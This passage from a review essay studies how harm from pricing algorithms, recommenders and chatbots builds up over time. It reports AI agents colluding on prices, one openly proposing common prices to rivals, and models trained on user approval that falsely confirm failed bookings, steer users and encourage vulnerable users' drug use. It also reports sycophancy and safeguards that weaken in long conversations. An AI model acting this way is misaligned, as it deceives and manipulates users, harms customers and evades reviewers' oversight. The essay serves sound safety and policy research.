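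Calvano and colleagues argued that this was collusion, which economists define as sellers keeping prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them, so that undercutting is unprofitable. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other lowered its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers acknowledged that learning usually took hundreds of thousands of periods.

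Critics have offered a less strategic explanation for apparent collusion. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence*, showed that it could come from too little exploration. In the model of *Learning to Charge More* (2025), sellers stop experimenting before they learn what undercutting is worth, and their prices stay fixed. *Artificial Collusion* adds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues maintain that their result is genuine collusion, but accept that some algorithms reach high prices even where collusion is impossible.

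The replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports the critics on the main point. They stopped all learning and tested the finished policies. A forced price cut produced the familiar drop and recovery, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs a forced price rise also made the other seller lower its price. The one-period cut used in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the calculated best departure from the usual prices raised profits by 17.5% on average. The sellers had kept prices high because they had never found this more profitable strategy.

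They also paired sellers that had trained with different partners. Prices had been about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and they fell to about 13% of the way. Calvano and colleagues had already tried new pairings with learning left on, and the sellers partly recovered their extra profits. If regulators made firms change their algorithms to restore competition, the benefit to customers might therefore be temporary where sellers keep learning.

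The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since customers pay the same high price either way. If incomplete learning causes the high prices, better learning may bring them down. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

In either case, no single price would look improper to a reviewer. A price of 1.78 for something that costs 1 breaks no rule, and there is no message or agreement to find. A reviewer who knew the competitive price could spot the overcharge in any period, but reviewers of real markets are not given that price. Finding out why the price is high requires an experiment like the forced price cuts, and a reviewer who ran only the original version would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

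### Language models as sellers

Language models have finished most of their training before they set a price, so they avoid the main practical objection to the early pricing experiments, which was that the agents learned slowly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding a price war.

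Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, with 21 runs each. One prompt repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Neither prompt would look suspicious to a lawyer, but the first led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

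The researchers also tested whether the models' notes affected their prices. Of about 88,000 sentences in the notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. The researchers returned each run to an early period, replaced a model's notes with a sentence of this kind, and let it choose a price again. The new prices were substantially higher. A reviewer would probably take such a note for ordinary business caution.

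High prices are less robust when the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers' planning horizons, data and number.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with long horizons | 22% |
| One with a long horizon, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
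| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three with long horizons | 36% |
| Four with long horizons | 11% |
| Five with long horizons | 3% |

The effect nearly disappeared with five sellers, as standard theory would suggest, but three sellers charged more than two did. Using models of different sizes did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

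The results also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper one won all the customers, which normally drives prices close to cost. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period still kept prices high. Other models saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set a range of prices with a probability for each. When two of these competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

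Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the prompt and the underlying model is not enough, because the same model can behave differently under another arrangement. In some mixed markets, one model held its price high while the other learned how far to undercut it. Each lower price would look like healthy competition to a reviewer, even though both sellers kept their prices above cost.

Sometimes a single output reveals the coordination. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents while running a business in a test called Vending-Bench. The model later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Anyone reading the proposal could have objected to it, but the agents in the other experiments coordinated silently, so there was no proposal to object to.

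### Models trained on users' approval

Developers can also train a model on the reactions of the people who use it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. The model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then repeated the process with the new version, which made the experiment a case of behavioural feedback.

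Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, where simulated users wanted approval for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

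Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment under the more realistic assumption that only 2% of users, rather than all of them, reward bad advice. They also gave the model some background on each user. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else, even when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

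How much a reviewer would notice depends on the setting. Encouragement to take drugs is plainly unacceptable in a single reply, and another language model could usually recognise it. The difficulty is finding the reply. A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A standard benchmark may include no such users. After the 2% experiment, the model scored no differently on tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

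A false booking confirmation looks fine unless the reviewer can see that the tool failed. If the model instead asks whether the user really wants to travel in bad weather, the reply may look fine even to a reviewer who can see the failure. To recognise the question as a tactic, the reviewer would have to compare many conversations and notice that the model discouraged travel more often after an error.

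The researchers' attempts to fix the problem made some of it harder to detect. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model's benchmark scores improved, but its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard, because that reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

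These experiments show how an incentive can shape a model, but not how often that happens with real people. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their settings as unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones, of up to ten turns, was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. The harm therefore built up over rounds of training, and the study did not test what happens over a long relationship with one user. The pattern also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

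Later work covers parts of the gap. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examines models that compete for an audience, again with simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses human participants in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or decisions. A reviewer can measure only the first from the conversations alone. The study does not train models on the participants' approval, so it does not settle whether training on real users' approval would also produce the targeting found by Williams and colleagues. The closest evidence they cite is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

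### Agents that change themselves

An agent can also become less safe by changing itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, called this "misevolution" and looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to complete a task).

In their clearest memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. It successfully carried out 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%.

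The notes came from legitimate work, so a reviewer reading them one by one would have had little reason to object. Checking each output could still work in this case, because a reviewer would have immediately seen that the code was harmful. But a safety test run before the agent wrote its notes would be badly out of date. The comparison does not show whether the content of the notes caused the change or whether any long block of programming advice would have had a similar effect.

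In a second memory experiment, the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves. They gave seven leading models 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and how users had rated them. More than 60% of the time, several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that had earned good ratings before but were wrong for the new case. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe answer.

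Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A reviewer might have approved that refund as a gesture of goodwill. The timing is approximate because each test had only ten questions, but the example shows that a clean record over 50 rounds may not predict safe behavior in the next ten.

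Retraining reduced safety more gradually. Two models that generated their own practice problems became less safe over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues found that safety could fall even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to use a computer lost its caution about phishing websites.

Changes to a workflow can also look harmless. An automated search for better coding performance selected a procedure that writes three answers and combines them into a final one. Someone who approved the procedure by reading it would have seen only a common way to improve accuracy, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the last step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

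The evidence on tools is harder to interpret as drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents created a tool for a harmless job and could then reuse it in a task where security mattered. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. One agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records without removing ages and postcodes, which can also identify people. Approving the tool for its first use, where it was adequate, did not make the second use safe. In a separate test, agents almost never rejected outside software with hidden malicious code. That is a serious weakness, but the agents had not changed beforehand, so a test of a single decision could have revealed it.

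Simple warnings reduced unsafe behavior but did not eliminate it. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A similar instruction reduced unsafe answers in the customer-service, sales, medical and finance cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. A warning to check outside software worked better, raising one model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69%.

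A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), again tests agents that save highly rated experiences and later retrieve the ones most similar to a new request. A high rating may reflect what pleased a user at the time, and the saved experience can influence a decision each time the agent retrieves it. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, notes about trivial coding chores made agents less careful with payments, which suggests that experience saved from one kind of task can affect decisions in another.

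## Field studies of deployed systems

The sellers and chatbots in these experiments dealt with simulated customers and users. Field studies observe real ones, but the researchers rarely control the system and often cannot see how it works. To show that harm built up, a study has to follow the same people or markets over time and compare them with others with less exposure. Much of the evidence cited for cumulative harm lacks the follow-up, the comparison, or both.

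### A biased health score

American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients.

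The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. But the health system had spent about $1,800 less per patient each year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate how ill the Black patients were.

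Stewart presents this as harm that only analysis of a trajectory can reveal, but concedes that it involves a badly chosen target and is not a pure case of ethical non-closure. The concession matters more, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with diagnoses across many patients, and could have done so with one day's scores. A reviewer who saw only one patient's score would need other patients' data to find the problem, not a record of earlier decisions.

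The remedy was also static. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. In a separate simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, and the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Stewart mistakenly attributes this larger increase to changing the target.

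A patient who misses out on the programme may receive less care, cost less and get another low score the next year, creating a feedback loop. But the programme also aimed to prevent expensive hospital stays, so enrolment might lower later costs instead. The study measured neither effect. Researchers could measure them by following patients just above and just below the cut-off for several years.

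### German petrol stations

Petrol stations provide stronger evidence of a delayed effect. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. Software that learns from the results of its own prices became widely available in 2017, according to trade publications. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a study of the software's effects, reports that, according to the developers, most customers let the software set prices without human intervention.

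No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so in the full study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. According to Clark and Ershov, the researchers used four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. They found the week with the sharpest break in each marker and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving, though a few will coincide by chance because every station has some week in which its pricing changed most.

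Adopters may also differ from other stations, since a capable manager might both buy software and find other ways to raise profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a substitute for the individual station's decision, reasoning that headquarters would make adoption cheaper for reasons unrelated to any one manager. Using this method, they found that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The method fails if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time.

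Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins when stations without a local rival adopted the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at stations without rivals too.

A 2020 version of the work by Assad put the rise at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. A 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues put it at 38%, and found no change where only one station adopted. That draft used three markers and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its pattern, which was the same in every version.

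The 2021 draft also reports that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so a regulator who compared prices after six months would have found no effect. Once both had adopted it, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. Assad and colleagues concluded that the software had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. A year is fast enough to matter to a firm, contrary to critics of the pricing simulations, who had objected that such learning was too slow.

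Prices in those two-station markets rose by an average of 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, which a driver would hardly notice.

This design can establish that margins changed after adoption and that the change came late, but not that the software's learning caused the delay, because the researchers never saw the algorithms. Developers may have updated their products during that year, or station owners may have gradually let the software control more prices. Rival stations may also have bought the same product, which could coordinate their prices without learning to do so. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software partly to find out how often that happens. The price records in the 2021 draft end in December 2018, about 18 months after most stations adopted, which is too soon to tell whether margins kept rising.

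### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

In Ensign's urn model, police records and patrols reinforce each other until one district gets nearly all the patrols. The closest field test is *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018). It uses a Los Angeles trial in which a random draw decided each day whether officers received a map of likely crime locations from an algorithm or from a human analyst. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm.

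The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm and days when they did not. Total arrests in each police division fell or stayed the same on days when they used it. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm had picked, but those places also had more crime. After adjustment for this, the arrest rate was no higher there than elsewhere.

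This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but weak evidence about a feedback loop, because the trial compared algorithm days with analyst days in the same divisions. A crime recorded on an algorithm day entered the records that everyone, including the analysts, used the next day. If a loop had gradually distorted those records, it would have affected both kinds of day, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. The comparison would also have missed any bias that the algorithm and the analysts already shared.

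The type of crime also matters. The algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves. In She and colleagues' simulation, the loop weakened as police learned of more crime outside the places the model chose, so the models also predict a small effect here. The result is little reassurance about drug offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them. To test the loop directly, a police force would have to assign whole districts to one method for years and keep their records separate.

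### Recommendations on YouTube

Stewart's main example of non-closure is a series of permissible recommendations that leads a viewer towards extreme videos. The example is based on *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), in which Ribeiro and colleagues analysed more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels. Many people who had commented on milder channels later commented on far-right ones. The researchers also found routes from the milder channels to more extreme ones in the recommendations they collected, but far-right videos appeared only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations.

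The comment data covered the same people for years, which few later studies have done. But it could not show whether people moved between channels because of a recommendation, a link from another site or an existing interest. The recommendations were collected without a personal viewing history, so they did not show what the commenters had seen. Ledwich and Zaitsev's *Algorithmic Extremism* (2020) also used recommendations that were not personalised, but reached the opposite conclusion, that YouTube mostly steered viewers towards mainstream channels. Both audits are now mainly of historical interest, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline content.

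Researchers cannot separate a recommender's influence from a viewer's taste using viewing records alone. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people can only click on what they have seen, so a missing click may mean the system never showed the item. Researchers have tried to get around this by using automated viewers whose tastes they control.

Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts on videos with different political leanings and then followed the recommendations. Partisan accounts received recommendations that matched their leanings, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but about 36% of the accounts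 encountered at least one. A small share of recommendations can therefore reach many viewers when each viewer receives many recommendations, though encountering one such video does not amount to radicalisation.

These accounts had no intentions of their own, so they could not show what a real viewer would have watched without the recommender. *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) addressed this with automated viewers that first copied the histories of real users. Some then kept copying what the user had watched, while others followed only the recommendations. Those that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

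The same study measured how long past viewing affected recommendations. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, regardless of the history's length. The homepage adjusted more slowly. This is direct evidence against a simple ratchet, in which each partisan video permanently makes later recommendations more partisan. Because the viewers were automated, the finding covers only the system's behaviour, not changes in people's opinions.

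Records from real viewers support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans and found that a small group, already high in racial and gender resentment, accounted for most viewing of extremist and similar channels. Many in this group subscribed to the channels or reached them through outside links. Viewers who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels. The tracking took place in 2020, so the study cannot rule out that the older recommender helped create this audience.

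In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and altered YouTube's real recommendations to be balanced or slanted. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, slanted recommendations had little consistent effect on people's views about policy. The researchers argue that those who claim large effects now bear the burden of proof. They acknowledge that their manipulations were brief, and that academic experiments can reliably detect only effects above a certain size. An effect too small to detect after one exposure could still matter if it accumulated over many.

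### Feeds that people use for weeks

Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

Two later experiments on X found larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. The order of a feed can therefore affect how people feel about their political opponents, but the experiment did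 not measure how much X's own ranking does so, or whether the effect would accumulate or fade with longer exposure.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether effects accumulate. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Users who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or hostility between parties.

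This asymmetry arose because the algorithm led users to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. The algorithm's past choices therefore continued to affect what users saw after it stopped ranking their posts. The preference models assume this kind of feedback loop, although the lasting change here was in which accounts users followed and not necessarily in their underlying tastes.

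The finding also affects how to interpret the Facebook result. A trial that switches off a ranked feed measures the effect of removing it from people who have already used it for years. If the feed mainly influences whom they follow, removing it for three months would have little effect, even if introducing it had a large one. The evidence for this finding still comes from only one platform over seven weeks, and it does not support the stronger claim that ranking makes people progressively more hostile or extreme.

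### What happens within a chatbot conversation

Chatbots can influence a person through repeated replies. The largest study of such conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for the potential to disempower users in three ways: distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values.

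Of the three kinds of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates of moderate or severe potential of any kind ranged from below 1% in conversations about software development to about 8% in those about relationships and lifestyle. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the assistant wrote and regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to mention it.

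A rate per conversation doesn't measure the risk to each person. Sharma and colleagues estimate that each day, a service with 100 million daily conversations would produce about 76,000 severe cases of disempowerment potential. They analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they cannot tell whether these cases would involve 76,000 people once or a much smaller group repeatedly. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, because disempowerment potential was much more common when users were vulnerable or dependent on the assistant.

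The study found evidence that risk accumulated within single conversations. Where the assistant risked distorting someone's beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Users presented a suspicion, the assistant confirmed it, and the users then built a larger claim on that confirmation. Where the risk involved moral judgements or delegated decisions, it more often stayed at the same level throughout.

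A reviewer could object to many of the worst replies without seeing the conversation history, such as when an assistant tells someone that intelligence agencies are definitely stalking them. Scripted messages are harder to judge individually. In one group of conversations, which contained 50 to 100 or more exchanges, the assistant wrote a user's romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Help with one message is ordinary, but it becomes concerning when the user never writes their own.

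Sharma and colleagues examined trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Higher-risk topics became more common, and the rate also rose within those topics. The researchers could not identify the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Because the collection of conversations changed over time, the trend does not show what happened to any individual.

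Users gave these conversations more positive ratings than average, except when there were signs that they had already acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Ratings were lower in those cases, often because the user expressed regret. Williams and colleagues' experiments showed what a model can learn when developers train it directly on such approval. Anthropic's own training signal was less worrying, but it did not correct the problem. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, selecting replies with a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers neither increased nor reduced disempowering replies by much.

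### Trials lasting several weeks

Trials that follow the same users can test what the Claude study could not. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

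On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial, but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

The study's most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness that was already growing could have led to heavier use. The study randomly assigned only voices and topics, which were also the subject of its registered questions, set out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

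Even the randomised comparisons need careful interpretation. With daily use held constant, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text. But the voices also increased daily use, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice, and adjusting for a variable that the treatment changes can distort the treatment's estimated effect.

The trial was also a rather mild test of accumulation. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and it hardly changed over the four weeks. This is some evidence against rapidly escalating use among ordinary adults, but we can infer little from it about people who talk to a companion for hours.

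*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did include people without a chatbot. It assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

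*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the best design for separating the effects of repeated use from those of a single encounter. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talk to one only once during the month. They randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot, which they made by adjusting the model's internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship.

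At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists also describe in addiction. But much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may have been a response to the trial ending.

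People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics did, and the difference grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Four weeks of use had no measurable benefit for psychological or social health. Giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

These results show that some effects of a chatbot change with repeated use, so a single session can overstate or understate them. A developer who tested the warm version for one day would overestimate how much people would enjoy it and underestimate how attached they would later become. Attachment is not itself an injury, and the trial was too short to show whether it leads to one.

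### A year with an AI companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional or custom-made characters, for an average of 12 months. People who used it more intensively at the start later relied on it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described their use as involving some companionship rose from 173 to 217.

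More intensive use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly. It predicted continued intensive use, which was associated with slightly lower well-being. The combined association was very small, at about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of initial use. Spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link between later use and well-being.

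This pattern fits the idea that a companion gradually displaces human company. It also fits the idea that people turn to the chatbot because they have less company, since the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have become unhappier and then turned to the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start, but that cannot rule out such a change between the surveys.

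Dropout adds further uncertainty. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using Character.AI. The study would underestimate the harm if the people doing worst were less likely to reply, and overestimate it if satisfied users lost interest in responding. More frequent surveys could at least show whether heavier use comes before or after the loss of human contact.

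## Incidents in which harm built up before it was noticed

Researchers doing the field studies mostly had to infer how a system worked from its effects. After a public failure, a company sometimes explains what it had tested and why the problem got through. Such an account can establish that a failure happened and how it escaped notice, but not how common such failures are, because companies rarely write one about a release that went well and can't write one about a failure nobody has found.

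### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

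OpenAI's automated tests of the update's skills and behaviour gave generally good results. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but the people at risk here were ordinary users. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users on the new version with others on the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called that the wrong decision.

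The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the old rewards gave an honest reply 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes moved the balance 1.25 points towards flattery. The honest reply would still lead by 1.75 points after any one change and by 0.5 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply would lead by 0.75 and training would begin to favour it. A developer who tested each change separately would miss this, because the honest reply would score higher in every test.

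But OpenAI also tested the combined model, so the combination can't be the whole explanation. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem, and a model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval. Williams and colleagues had already produced a similar failure with simulated users.

This makes the update a mixed example of cumulative risk. Small changes in training added up to a large one, but many of the resulting replies were objectionable on their own. Anyone who read the affirmations about hunger could have rejected them without knowing what came before. A test for sycophancy in single replies might well have caught the fault, and OpenAI promised to add one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, however, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions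 with ChatGPT "evolve over time". That explanation is plausible, given how much people's reactions to a chatbot changed in the four-week trials, but neither statement includes measurements of the same users over time.

OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

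A few days can still matter when a system has 500 million weekly users. The expected harm before a correction is roughly

harms per day × (days to notice + days to correct)

The true rate of harm is unknown, but if the update had harmed one user in 100,000 each week, it would have harmed about 700 people a day, or nearly 2,900 over four days.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations, and to test some releases with volunteers first. It also promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B results are good. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

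### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed a problem that depends more clearly on the length of a sequence. Since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively to people who mention it, and separate classifiers blocked replies that went against this training. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

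A reviewer could recognise that later answer as a failure by reading it alone, but a test made up of short conversations would never produce it. Suppose that the safeguards fail on 0.1% of risky messages at the start of a conversation, that this rate rises steadily to 2% by the hundredth, and that the failures are independent. A tester who tried only the first ten messages would see at least one failure in about 1.8% of conversations. Assuming a constant rate, the tester would then predict a failure in about 17% of conversations with 100 risky messages, whereas the correct figure is about 65%.

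OpenAI's statement gives no real figures of this kind, and no length at which the weakening starts. The company said only that it had learned of the problem "over time" and gave no date of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. It also found that classifiers had sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and let through content they should have blocked, a fault that can occur in the first exchange.

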